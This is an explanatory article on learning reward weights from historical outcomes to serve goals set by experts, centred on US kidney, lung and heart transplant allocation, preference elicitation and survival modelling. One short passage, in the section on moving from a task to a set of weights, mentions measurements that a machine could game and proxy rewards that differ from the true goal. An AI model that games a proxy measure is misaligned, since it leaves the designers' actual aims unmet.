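# Learning reward weights from historical outcomes to carry out goals stated by experts

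## Goals, outcomes and the reward for a single decision

Learning reward weights from historical outcomes is a way of building automated decision systems. People state what the system should achieve, and a computer works out from past records how much each detail of a case should count towards that aim. This is useful because experts usually think about a system as a whole, while the software handles one case at a time. A transplant committee may want donated organs to add as many years of life as possible, and a news site may want readers who still subscribe next year. To pick the best option in each case, the software needs a number for every option, and few experts can supply those numbers.

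Most of the research concerns organ allocation, recommender systems (software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees) and simulated robots. Kidney exchange, in which patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, provided an early and unusually clear example of the idea. *FutureMatch* (2015), a framework that grew out of running the computing for a large nationwide exchange, starts from an objective that experts choose, such as keeping transplanted kidneys working for as long as possible. It then uses data to make the objective concrete and to find ways to achieve it.

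### Why the goal does not settle the case

The stated goal is the result that experts want from the whole system. In *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) aim to maximize the total life-years gained from heart transplants. The life-years gained for one patient are the expected survival with the transplant minus the expected survival without it. The total is the sum of those differences over every transplant during the period.

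A goal of this kind ranks complete histories of who received which heart. Given two such histories and a reliable figure for what each heart added, anyone could calculate which was better. But a donor heart can't be stored for long, so when one arrives, somebody must immediately choose a compatible patient or discard it. Scoring the candidates requires a forecast of each patient's life with and without this heart, and no record ever shows both for the same person. It also requires some idea of which donors will come next, because a patient who doesn't get this heart may have many other chances or none. Two doctors who agree on the goal can disagree about any of these forecasts, and therefore about which patient should get the heart.

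The usual rules of thumb, which give the heart to the sickest or the healthiest patient, do not reliably pick the patient who would gain the most life-years either. The sickest patient may die soon after surgery even with a good heart, and the healthiest may have years to live without one. Zilberstein and colleagues note that ranking by life-years gained favours neither group as such, because it puts first the patient with the largest difference between forecast survival with a transplant and without one.

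### A score as a weighted sum

A decision is one choice among the options open at one moment, such as whether to give a donor heart to one patient, to another, or to nobody. A feature is a fact about an option that someone can measure or estimate before choosing, such as a patient's blood type or the distance between two hospitals. An outcome is a recorded result that is relevant to the goal, such as how many years a recipient lived.

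Turning a goal into a measurable outcome takes work. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, illustrate this with car journeys. They start from wishes such as avoiding traffic and construction, ask why each one matters, and arrive at "minimize time", which they measure as the duration of the trip in seconds. Avoiding collisions is harder to measure. They suggest using peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but these are stand-ins, since a car can brake hard without hitting anything.

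The per-decision reward is the number that scores one option. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The usual form is a weighted sum:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a feature of the option, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. A policy is a rule for picking an option in each situation. The simplest policy computes r for every option and picks the one with the highest r.

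The United States has allocated lungs with a score of this kind since early 2023. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplantation, explains the calculation in its *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*. A scale converts each of a candidate's eight features into a rating between 0 and 100%. Each rating is multiplied by the feature's weight, and the score is the sum of the eight products, at most about 100. The candidate with the highest score gets the first offer. Expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after transplant each have a weight of 23.6111. Being under 18 at registration has a weight of 18.8889, and placement efficiency, which reflects the distance the lungs must travel, has a weight of 15. Blood type, height, antibodies that rule out many donors, and having been a living donor each have a weight of 4.7222.

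The waiting-list rating is higher for patients with less time left. If d is the number of days out of the next 365 that a patient can expect to live without a transplant, the rating is (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24. An adult with 100 expected days gets a rating of about 39%, which is multiplied by the weight to give 9.2 points. The rating for survival after transplant rises linearly with expected days of life over five years (1,826 days). If the same patient can expect 913 of those days, the rating is 50%, which adds 11.8 points.

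The two survival weights are equal, but a day of survival is not worth the same in both features. One extra day after transplant is always worth about 0.013 points. One day less of survival on the waiting list is worth about 0.22 points to a patient with almost no time left, and less than 0.01 to a patient who will probably live out the year. So a good part of the priority for urgent patients comes from the curve of the rating scale, which the list of weights doesn't show. HRSA says the shapes of the scales come from "data analysis or value judgements".

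The standard defence of the weighted sum is also that its features can be nonlinear. Shi and Knox, drawing on early work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, make this argument and add that a linear reward keeps the computation feasible and that people can read it. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum of patient features is too restrictive for allocating donor hearts, because it leaves out how a particular patient and donor fit together and cannot fully adapt as organs arrive and the waiting list changes. A designer can add a feature for each combination that matters, but must first know which combinations those are.

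Only the proportions between weights affect a choice. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every score by ten and leaves the order of the options unchanged. In Shi and Knox's geometric terms, the direction of the weight vector matters, but its length does not. For example, in August 2026 the social network X published the weights it uses to rank posts in its "For you" feed, and Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as a like. A reader can infer something from that ratio about how the feed ranks two posts, but not what X wants the feed to achieve or whether copied links bring that about.

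### Decisions in sequence

Most of these systems make more than one decision. In a sequential decision problem, each choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. For example, a transplant removes one patient from the waiting list and leaves the others to wait. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, and a number of steps. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in every state at every step, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards.

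In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this formalism for simulated robots, with a linear reward that scores the features of a robot's whole path. They point out that the formalism's main omission is where the reward comes from. It defines the best behaviour for a given reward, but in practice a designer has to write that reward.

The reward a designer writes will seldom match exactly what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a reward as a function that assigns a number to each outcome, regardless of how the outcome came about. The true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. Because it is too complex to write down exactly, the machine optimises an approximation called a proxy reward. Scoring a single decision is a further difficulty because the outcome has not happened yet. The score has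 to be computed from features available beforehand, and the weights have to capture how those features relate to the outcome.

### Frail and robust patients

In an invented example, a hospital has one treatment to give and two patients who could use it, one frail and one robust. The stated goal is to maximise life-years gained.

| Patient | Years of life untreated | Years of life treated | Life-years gained |
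|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Robust | 8 | 10 | 2 |

If the frail patient gets the treatment, the frail patient lives 6 years and the robust patient 8, a total of 14. If the robust patient gets it, they live 2 and 10 years, a total of 12. Treating the frail patient therefore serves the goal better, and over a hundred such pairs it adds 200 years of life.

Let x₁ be 1 for a frail patient and 0 otherwise, and x₂ be 1 for a robust patient and 0 otherwise, so that each patient's reward is the weight for that patient's group. A computer can then fit the weights, choosing them so that the rewards come as close as possible to some quantity in the records. If that quantity is survival after treatment, the weights are 6 for frail and 10 for robust, and the robust patient gets the treatment. If it is the gain from treatment, the weights are 4 and 2, and the frail patient gets the treatment.

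The computer could also fit the weights to what doctors did. Suppose that the hospital's doctors always preferred robust patients. Any weights that put robust above frail would then reproduce their choices, whether frail gets 1 and robust 2 or frail gets 1 and robust 200, and the computer would again choose the robust patient. The doctors may have had good reasons, such as complications in frail patients that the two features leave out, or some other goal, but the weights would be the same if the doctors had merely followed habit.

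The weights of 6 and 10 predict survival after treatment perfectly, and a hospital that checked them against its own follow-up data would find nothing wrong. But the goal concerns the gain from treatment. The two are easy to confuse because a hospital can observe survival after treatment directly, while calculating the gain requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

### Where the weights come from

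One way to get weights is to ask people. Valapour and colleagues describe how the US transplant network did this for allocating lungs. Several rounds of revealed-preference analysis, which infers priorities from the choices people make, led to weights of 15% for candidate biology and 20% for patient access. The committee wanted to know more about the effects of different weights for medical urgency, survival after transplant and placement efficiency, so the researchers simulated several combinations. Shi and Knox's method constructs pairs of imaginary results, has a person choose the better one in each pair, and rules out the weights that disagree with each choice.

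Methods that learn from history work with material that already exists, and it comes from four sources:

- Recorded outcomes: *FutureMatch* learns the quality of each possible kidney match from data on all live-donor kidney transplants in the United States since 1987.
- Past experiments: a company that once gave randomly chosen users different versions of its service can find out which early measurements went with good results much later, and weight those measurements accordingly.
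- Past decisions: in inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour that it assumes to be roughly optimal and infers the reward that would explain it.
- An earlier written reward: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy reward as evidence about the true reward, and interpret it in light of the situations for which the designer wrote it.

Doctors' choices, survival records, experiments and hand-written rewards all reflect past practice, meaning the policy, written or not, that people followed when the data were produced. Doctors' choices are themselves past practice. Survival records exist only for patients somebody decided to treat, an experiment covers only the versions a company thought worth trying, and a designer writes a reward with familiar situations in mind.

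Suppose the doctors in the example had always preferred frail patients. Weights fitted to their choices would reverse, while weights fitted to life-years gained would stay at 4 and 2, provided the hospital could still estimate both survival times correctly. That is hard under confounding, when the treated patients already differed from the untreated ones. Fitted weights track the stated goal if they follow it and would have been the same under a different past practice. A system whose weights do not track the goal may still run smoothly and agree with experienced staff, because it repeats what they used to do. For each of the four sources, the question is whether the weights follow the goal or past practice.

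## What experts decide and what is left to the data

Before a computer can fit weights to a goal, somebody has to choose the goal. John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm, who designed *FutureMatch*, argue that committees often confuse the end, which is what the system should achieve, with the means of achieving it, such as whom to match now. In their example, an expert says that a kidney exchange should increase total matches by giving preference to highly sensitized patients, whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys, because these patients will be difficult to match in the future. The end is more matches, and the preference is a means that works only if the expert's forecast is right.

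Dickerson and Sandholm conclude that experts should discuss only the ends, and that a model should learn the means from data. They write in *FutureMatch* that, in their experience, people handle the means poorly.

US kidney policy has often set goals and the means of reaching them together. OPTN (2015), the national transplant network, proposed giving more priority points in its kidney exchange to highly sensitized patients and to pairs with blood types that are difficult to match, because its kidney committee believed this would make access more equitable. When the Kidney Transplantation Committee proposed a new system for kidneys from deceased donors, it set goals, including longer survival after transplant and better access for biologically disadvantaged patients, but also means, such as a sliding scale of points for sensitized patients. On Dickerson and Sandholm's view, the committee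 should have set only the goals. The number of points needed to improve access by a given amount depends on which patients and donors arrive, and records can help estimate it.

### Three goals for kidney exchange

A kidney exchange uses a computer program that considers every possible transplant between the pairs and picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight. The goal determines the weights. *FutureMatch* covers three goals:

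- The most transplants: every possible transplant has the same weight.
- The most transplants, with extra weight for hard-to-match patients: a transplant for one of these patients counts β times as much as any other.
- The longest graft survival: a possible transplant has a higher weight if the kidney is likely to last longer in that patient, according to a survival model that learns from past transplants.

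Even the first goal needs careful wording, because a match is only a planned transplant. Dickerson (2018), in *Efficient, Ethical, & Fair Matching Market Design via Optimization*, reports that only around 10–15% of the swaps and chains selected by the US exchange's program led to a transplant. An exchange that maximizes matches may therefore not get the most transplants. *FutureMatch* has a second version of each goal that accounts for the probability that a planned transplant will go ahead.

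### Why records can't supply β

The second goal depends on who counts as hard to match. This is usually measured by a score from 0 to 100, which is higher the more donors are unsuitable for the patient. According to *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018), policymakers set the threshold for counting as hard to match, commonly at 80. There is a strong case for helping these patients. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) reports that their median wait is about three times that of patients who are easier to match, and notes that goals that only maximise a total will generally marginalise them.

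In an invented example, an exchange has to choose between two plans:

| Plan | Transplants | For hard-to-match patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 + 2β |
| B | 9 | 4 | 5 + 4β |

Plan A scores higher if β is below 1.5, and plan B scores higher if it is above. Good records could help forecast every number in the second and third columns, and could also show how long hard-to-match patients wait and how many die waiting. But two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether two more transplants for hard-to-match patients are worth one fewer transplant overall. That is a disagreement about β, and more records of outcomes would not settle it.

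If a computer fitted β to the plans that an exchange chose in the past, it would recover the priority the exchange used to give to hard-to-match patients, which the experts may want to change. In *FutureMatch*, the designers chose to try values of β from 1 to 5.

Records can still show how much each value of β would reduce the total number of transplants. Researchers call this reduction the price of fairness. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* says that a high degree of fairness often leads to a high price, although *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* proves that the price is small in a theoretical model. A better matching method can also make up for some of the loss. In tests on data from a real exchange, *FutureMatch* with a fairness goal did better on efficiency than ordinary matching that aimed only at efficiency. Ordinary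 matching considers only the patients and donors who are present, while *FutureMatch* also allows for those who may come later. A committee could use such results to learn that a certain β would mean three fewer transplants a year, but it would still have to decide whether the added fairness justifies that loss.

### Asking about patients

People can express a value judgement like β without naming a number, for example by choosing which of two patients should get an organ. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) collected such choices from people they recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

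Researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient a kidney policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age was the most popular, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health problems that people generally see as controllable, such as those caused by drinking, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and other health problems had 44 in favour and 9 against. The researchers then made up eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A new group of 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs. The young, otherwise healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the old patient who drank heavily and had had cancer won 6.4%.

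To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type of patient a score p. The probability that a person prefers patient i to patient j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The top patient's score was 1, and the runner-up, who differed only in having had cancer, scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of people would choose the top patient over the runner-up. Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean that saving the top patient is four times as important. The ratio of the scores measures how often people agree on who should come first. If nearly everyone slightly preferred one patient, the ratio would be very large.

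They then used the scores in a simulated kidney exchange, but only to break ties. Among the plans with the most possible transplants, the program picked the one with the highest total score. In 20 simulations of five years each, about 61.7% of pairs found a match, with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but when they were used, the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the change affected pairs with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB, which are the hardest to match.

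The exact scores made little difference. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, the program matched each type of patient about as often as before. This result depends on using the scores only to break ties. If an exchange also used them to decide how many people to treat, the original scores would favor one top-ranked patient over four second-ranked patients (4 × 0.236 = 0.944, which is less than 1), while the replacements would favor any two patients over any one. Freedman and colleagues avoided such decisions because they had never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients. Their finding therefore doesn't justify being less careful about the value of β, which is used to trade one kind of transplant against another.

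### Weights for the lung score

The weights of the US lung score also came partly from questions about decisions. The transplant network uses the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s that turns judgements about pairs of attributes into weights. Anyone can take part. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important when prioritizing a candidate, if all else is equal (network description quoted in Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*).

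Asking participants whether distance matters more than blood type leaves out the amounts. The answer depends on whether the organ must travel 50 miles or 1,500, and on how much harder it is for patients with one blood type to find a donor. Participants may also base their answers on forecasts. For example, they may favour short distances because they expect long ones to damage lungs, which is a claim about means that transplant records could test.

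In HRSA's guide, placement efficiency gets 15 points, and the other seven weights split the remaining 85 in the ratio 5:5:4:1:1:1:1. People could have agreed on these round numbers without a statistical fit, even though the final weights run to four decimal places and look like the output of one.

Before the committee finished, it saw system results in the simulations that Valapour and colleagues describe, so the process was more than a survey about patients. But the committee compared only a few candidate sets of weights. If it had stated a goal, a computer could have searched for the set that best served that goal.

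In a similar public exercise for kidneys, OPTN (2022) found that people within each demographic group gave varied answers, and that many comparisons therefore ended in a moderate preference or an even balance. This creates another difficulty, because two attributes can end up with equal weights either when everyone thinks they matter equally or when half the participants strongly favour one and half strongly favour the other.

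### Asking about results

Zilberstein and colleagues apply the distinction between ends and means to the questions people are asked. They argue that asking people to compare patients or attributes makes them think about the mechanism and doesn't give a computer a goal it can optimise. Their own survey asks people to compare results for the whole US heart transplant system. Respondents see six results for each of two options, and can choose A, B or "too close to call". In one sample question, option B has more life-years gained per donor than option A (10.4 against 9.7) and higher one-year survival on the waiting list (67.4% against 53.5%), but fewer patients from disadvantaged communities get a transplant under it (57.2% against 62.6%).

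The method assumes that a person's score for an option is a weighted sum of the six results. To find the weights, the program asks the person to choose between two options, and each answer rules out the weights that would have given the other option a higher score. For up to 30 questions, the program takes the weights in the middle of the remaining set and constructs two options that score equally under them, so that either answer removes a good part of the set. This can stall before the weights are precise, so a second stage starts from millions of candidate weights and discards those that the answers show can't be the best, until it reaches a chosen precision. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined method had 30% less error than a rival method that needs about as many questions.

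The survey went to members of academic communities. 26 people completed it, answering about 40 questions each, and another 22 gave up after 8 questions on average. Each person who finished then answered 10 random check questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80% without the "too close to call" answers. The figure rose to 91.2% when the researchers also accepted predictions that were wrong by up to 0.1 on the scale of the weighted sum.

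The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting score. They trained it on data from January to March 2019, using a method that imitates the choices a planner would have made with full knowledge of the future. They then simulated April to December 2019 and compared the policy with the current US policy, a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest forecast gain in life-years, and the best possible allocation in hindsight.

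| Result | Mean weight | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
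| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Weighted score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy does better than the current one on everything except distance. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the survey's finer detail. The greedy policy, which ignores five of the six goals, raises the score by 0.122, compared with 0.133 for the optimised policy. Including the other five weights mainly raises the transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups, which benefits those patients but is a small part of the total improvement.

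The ratios in the last row also need care because they depend on where the scale for each result starts. If every policy's score were higher by 0.5, the current policy would reach 0.84 of the hindsight score and the optimised policy 0.97, although nothing would have changed for any patient. The order of the policies is more informative. Also, experts wrote the current policy by hand, as a list of 68 priority tiers, without this score in mind.

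As with the lung score, the weights are hard to interpret without their scales. In this study, life-years gained has an average weight of 0.37 on a scale from 5 to 22 years per donor, and survival on the waiting list has an average weight of 0.28 on a scale from 50% to 100%. One more life-year per donor is therefore worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022, and one more percentage point of survival is worth 0.28/50, or 0.0056. So the average weights imply that respondents would give up almost four percentage points of waitlist survival for one more life-year per donor.

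### From a task to a set of weights

Zilberstein and colleagues chose those six results with clinical experts. Shi and Knox propose a more formal way to get from a task to a list of things to measure. Their first step is the questioning that turned wishes about traffic into a measurement of trip duration. They also address problems such as measurements a machine could game. They suggest adding other measurements until the only way to game all of them at once is to come close to doing what the designer wanted.

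This usually produces too many variables, so the second step reduces the number. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which others and gives each variable a cost. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every variable the designer cares about. For example, if distance and average speed were the only causes of a trip's duration, a designer who measured those two wouldn't have to measure duration.

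This step can partly undo the first. Most passengers care about duration for its own sake, and about speed and distance because they affect it. A person who has to say how much speed should count must therefore predict the effects of speed again. Replacing duration with its causes is harmless only if the diagram is complete and the designer derives the causes' weights from the weight on duration. Shi and Knox instead fit weights directly to the selected variables by asking for preferences.

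Their third step returns the set of admissible weights, which contains every combination consistent with all the answers so far. If all the admissible weights lead to the same option, no more questions are needed for that decision. Otherwise, the designer knows that choosing between the weights is still a value judgement that someone has to make.

The method chooses each question to split the remaining set of possible weights, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox see this consistency as an advantage, but it also means that one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights and no later answer will reveal the mistake. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for a small margin of error in each answer, which seems wise given that their fitted weights failed to predict about a quarter of the check answers. Shi and Knox report no tests of their procedure with people or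 on a real task.

### Can people choose ends before they know what is possible?

Zilberstein and colleagues ask about imaginary results, including ones that no current policy could achieve. They reason that what is achievable changes as medicine, the supply of donors and the patients change, so weights that don't depend on it remain usable. They contrast this with earlier work on kidney exchange that asked people to compare policies available at the time.

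The simulation shows a drawback of this choice. Survival on the waiting list received the second-largest weight, and in the sample question it differed by almost 14 percentage points between the options. Among the four simulated policies, it ranged only from 87.3% to 87.6%, so the respondents put much effort into a trade-off that hardly exists in practice. The current policy's 4.53 life-years per donor is also below the lowest value on the study's scale.

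People also change their minds when they see what a goal implies. In an interview with Marketplace, David Robinson describes how the US redesigned its rules for allocating kidneys. The doctors wanted to maximise the total years of people's lives. The objection was that this would always put the youngest and healthiest patients first, and a long process of input from patients and other non-experts shaped the final rule. Even a ranking by life-years gained would tend to favour the young, who have more years to gain. A committee that fixed its goal at the start and left the rest to a computer would have discovered this only after the computer ranked the patients.

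Instead of going back to assigning points, experts could state a goal, look at the best policy a computer finds for it, and revise the goal if they dislike the results. But their choice of goal would then depend partly on what they learn about the means of achieving it, so the work would no longer divide cleanly into experts setting a goal and a computer finding a policy. Both steps would be repeated, each informed by the other.

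### Values in the means

Some value judgements are about individual decisions and don't fit into a list of system results. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) gives the example of past organ donors who now need a transplant. Giving them priority seems a fair return for their gift, whether or not it encourages more people to donate. The US lung score has a weight for this, but none of the six heart goals covers it. A designer could add "transplant rate among past donors" as a seventh goal, but someone would have to think of it first. Asking experts about individual patients is a good way to find such reasons.

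Asking about patients can also bring up reasons that a committee might not want to act on. Freedman and colleagues' participants put more weight on past drinking than on past cancer. A survey about system results has no questions about drinking, so it leaves open whether a policy may consider it. A computer that maximises life-years will use whatever helps predict them. The forecasts in the heart study use 120 facts about the patient and donor to predict how long a transplant will last, and the survey did not cover which of these facts a policy may use. Most of Freedman and colleagues' participants did not accept race as a reason to prioritise a patient, and they would presumably object to using it even if doing so increased total life-years.

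The definitions also involve value judgements. In the heart study, patients count as biologically disadvantaged if their sensitization score is above 50 or they have blood type O, while 80 is a common sensitization threshold in kidney exchange. Moving the threshold changes which patients the policy helps, even if the weight stays at 0.10.

A weaker form of Dickerson and Sandholm's argument holds despite these objections. Experts have no special ability to work out how many priority points will produce a given result, and they should leave that to data. But besides saying what the system should achieve, they need to say which facts about a person it may use, what particular people are owed, and where to draw the lines between groups.

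### Whose ends?

Making the forecasts certainly requires medical training, but choosing between ends is a different task. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training is especially helpful for deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children. They still think that whoever judges should have access to expert advice, for example on the prospects of someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They recommend involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and don't advocate using their own weights in a real exchange.

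The heart study's weights have the same limitation. Of the 26 respondents, 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the Northeast of the United States. They don't represent large US transplant centres, although Zilberstein and colleagues compare the number of respondents to the number of those centres. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is about 0.03 to 0.04 for each of the two largest weights, so life-years gained might not have a larger weight than waitlist survival in a bigger sample.

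The respondents also disagreed with each other. The weight for biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so most people gave it little weight and a few gave it a lot. Averaging the weights counts every respondent equally, and the resulting policy maximises the sum of their scores. Zilberstein and colleagues mention other ways to combine preferences, including some that aim for fairness between respondents. A patient group might argue that people waiting for a heart should count for more than people who answered a university survey. Optimisation can't settle that dispute, because the objective depends on whose preferences count.

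### Is a weighted sum of results enough?

A linear goal fixes one exchange rate for all circumstances. If one life-year per donor is worth four points of waitlist survival when survival is 90%, it's worth four points when survival is 55%. Many people would disagree, since they would see a four-point drop from 55% as an emergency. A linear goal also can't express a minimum, such as a transplant rate for disadvantaged communities that must never fall below 50%, because a large enough gain in life-years would outweigh any drop in that rate.

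Zilberstein and colleagues defend the weighted sum in two ways. They prove that if a goal can be any function that prefers more of each good thing, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of results. This is a good reason to assume some structure, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right one. They also tested whether language models could do better, using the 13 respondents who had explained some of their choices in writing. They gave three models each person's answers and explanations and had the models predict that person's check answers. The weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time, and the best language-model method was right 79.2% of the time.

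That is some evidence that the respondents weren't following elaborate rules that a weighted sum would miss. But the test was small, with 13 people answering 10 check questions each, and two of the three models were also small. More importantly, the check questions were random, so few are likely to have concerned extreme results, where thresholds and minimums would matter most. A policy optimiser picks whichever policy scores highest, even if it leads to a combination of results that no respondent saw. A committee that cares about a minimum can impose it as a separate constraint and use the weights only to choose among the policies that meet it, much as Freedman and colleagues kept the number of transplants fixed and used their scores only to break ties.

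## Learning the value of a decision from recorded outcomes

Of the three goals in *FutureMatch*, only maximizing graft survival requires a forecast of how long each kidney will last. The exchange needs a separate forecast for each donor-patient pair, including pairs for which no transplant has taken place. Dickerson and Sandholm estimated these forecasts from records of past transplants.

### Kidneys that have not failed yet

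The records covered 75,264 transplants from living donors between November 1987 and June 2013. About 25% of the kidneys had failed. The other 75% had no recorded failure, so most records lacked the number the model was supposed to predict.

Some records end before the kidney fails, either because it is still working at the end of the data or because the patient stops reporting to the hospital. Statisticians call these records censored. They show that the kidney lasted at least until the last report, but not how much longer.

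Leaving out kidneys that are still working when the records end, or counting them as failures on that date, underestimates how long kidneys last, because the longest-lasting kidneys are the most likely to be still working. Suppose that three kidneys will last 3, 12 and 20 years, an average of 11.7, but that the third has been in place for only 9 years when the records end. Leaving it out gives an average of 7.5 years, and counting it as a failure at 9 years gives an average of 8.

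*FutureMatch* uses Cox regression, a method from 1972 that can learn from censored records. Instead of predicting a lifetime directly, it models the hazard, which is the rate at which kidneys that are still working at time t fail:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for every transplant. Each x is a feature of the donor and patient, and each b is a weight that the computer fits. The brackets contain a weighted sum like the ones that score decisions, but here a higher sum means a higher risk.

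To fit the weights, the computer goes through the recorded failures one at a time. If a kidney failed after four years, the computer compares it with every kidney that was still working and under observation four years after surgery. Under the model, the probability that this kidney would be the one to fail is its value of exp(b₁x₁ + …) divided by the total for the whole group. The computer chooses the weights that make the actual failures as probable as possible. A kidney that was working at its last report after nine years is included in comparisons up to that point but not in later ones. When a comparison has only two kidneys, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for their survey, with failures in place of votes.

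The method assumes that a kidney that drops out of the records has the same prospects as a similar one that stays in. If patients tend to stop reporting when they are doing badly, the model will overestimate how long kidneys last.

### From hazard to weight

Dickerson and Sandholm started with the recipient's age, the donor's age minus the recipient's age, blood type compatibility, and three kinds of tissue marker: HLA-A, HLA-B and HLA-DR. These markers help the immune system recognise foreign tissue, and each person has two of each kind, so a donor and recipient can have zero, one or two mismatches per kind. They dropped HLA-B because it had no significant effect on the hazard. Each additional HLA-DR mismatch multiplied the hazard by 1.087, so its fitted weight was ln 1.087, or about 0.083.

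Suppose a patient could get a kidney from Ann, who has no HLA-DR mismatches with the patient, or from Bob, who has two, and the donors are otherwise alike. The hazard for Bob's kidney is 1.087² = 1.18 times the hazard for Ann's. If Ann's kidney has a 50% chance of still working after 12 years, Bob's has a chance of 0.5 to the power 1.18, or 44%. If the hazard is constant over time, the median life is about 10.2 years for Bob's kidney, compared with 12 for Ann's.

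The formula applies the same ratio to every patient, in the first month and in the fifteenth year. It also averages over 26 years in which transplant medicine changed a great deal. A mismatch might matter more for some patients than for others, or less today than in 1987, and a single figure of 1.087 would not show these differences.

The last step turns the hazard into a weight for the possible transplant, and this weight is the per-decision reward. In *FutureMatch*, a lower risk gives a higher weight. That is enough to prefer Ann to Bob, but a kidney exchange adds up the weights of many transplants, so the size of each weight matters as well as the order. Suppose one plan has two transplants expected to last 18 years each, and another has three expected to last 11 years each. If the weight is expected years, the first plan scores higher, 36 to 33. If the weight is the chance of lasting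 five years, and the hazard is constant, the second scores higher, 1.9 to 1.5. The two weights favor different plans even though they rank any two transplants in the same order, since both fall as the hazard rises.

Since the goal is the total time that kidneys last, expected years is the right scale. Calculating expected years requires the baseline hazard as well as the fitted b's, because the b's only measure how much riskier one transplant is than another.

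The formula includes both ages, so age affects who gets a kidney unless the experts rule this out beforehand. The size of this effect depends on the records.

These weights score a transplant only by how long the kidney would last. *FutureMatch* then adjusts them with potentials, which estimate what a patient or donor would be worth to later matches.

### Subtracting survival without a transplant

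A committee that wants kidneys to last needs only a forecast of graft survival. If the goal is life-years gained, it also needs to forecast how long the patient would live without the transplant, as in the example of the frail and robust patients. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits one survival model for a given heart in a given patient and another for the same patient on the waiting list, and takes the difference between their predictions.

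They built a simulator of US heart allocation around this difference, with data on adults from a national registry that goes back to 1987. It uses three forecasts:

| Forecast | Method | Examples | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a hospital accepts an offered heart | Decision trees | 756,299 | 100 | 0.895 |
| Survival of the transplanted heart | Cox regression | 60,055 | 120 | 0.600 |
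| Survival on the waiting list | Cox regression | 120,282 | 30 | 0.726 |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, and guessing would score 50%. For the survival models, this measure is called the concordance index, or C-index, and it uses only pairs in which the records show who survived longer. Given two such heart recipients, the model correctly predicts which heart lasted longer only 60% of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues say this is on par with the best models for the task. Predicting whether a recipient will survive one or three years is easier, but those predictions aren't enough to calculate life-years gained.

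The model of waiting-list survival treats patients who got a heart as censored on the day of the transplant. This is reasonable if, without the transplant, they would have lived about as long as similar patients who kept waiting. But US policy gives priority to the sickest patients, so if the 30 features don't fully capture how sick patients were, the forecasts are confounded.

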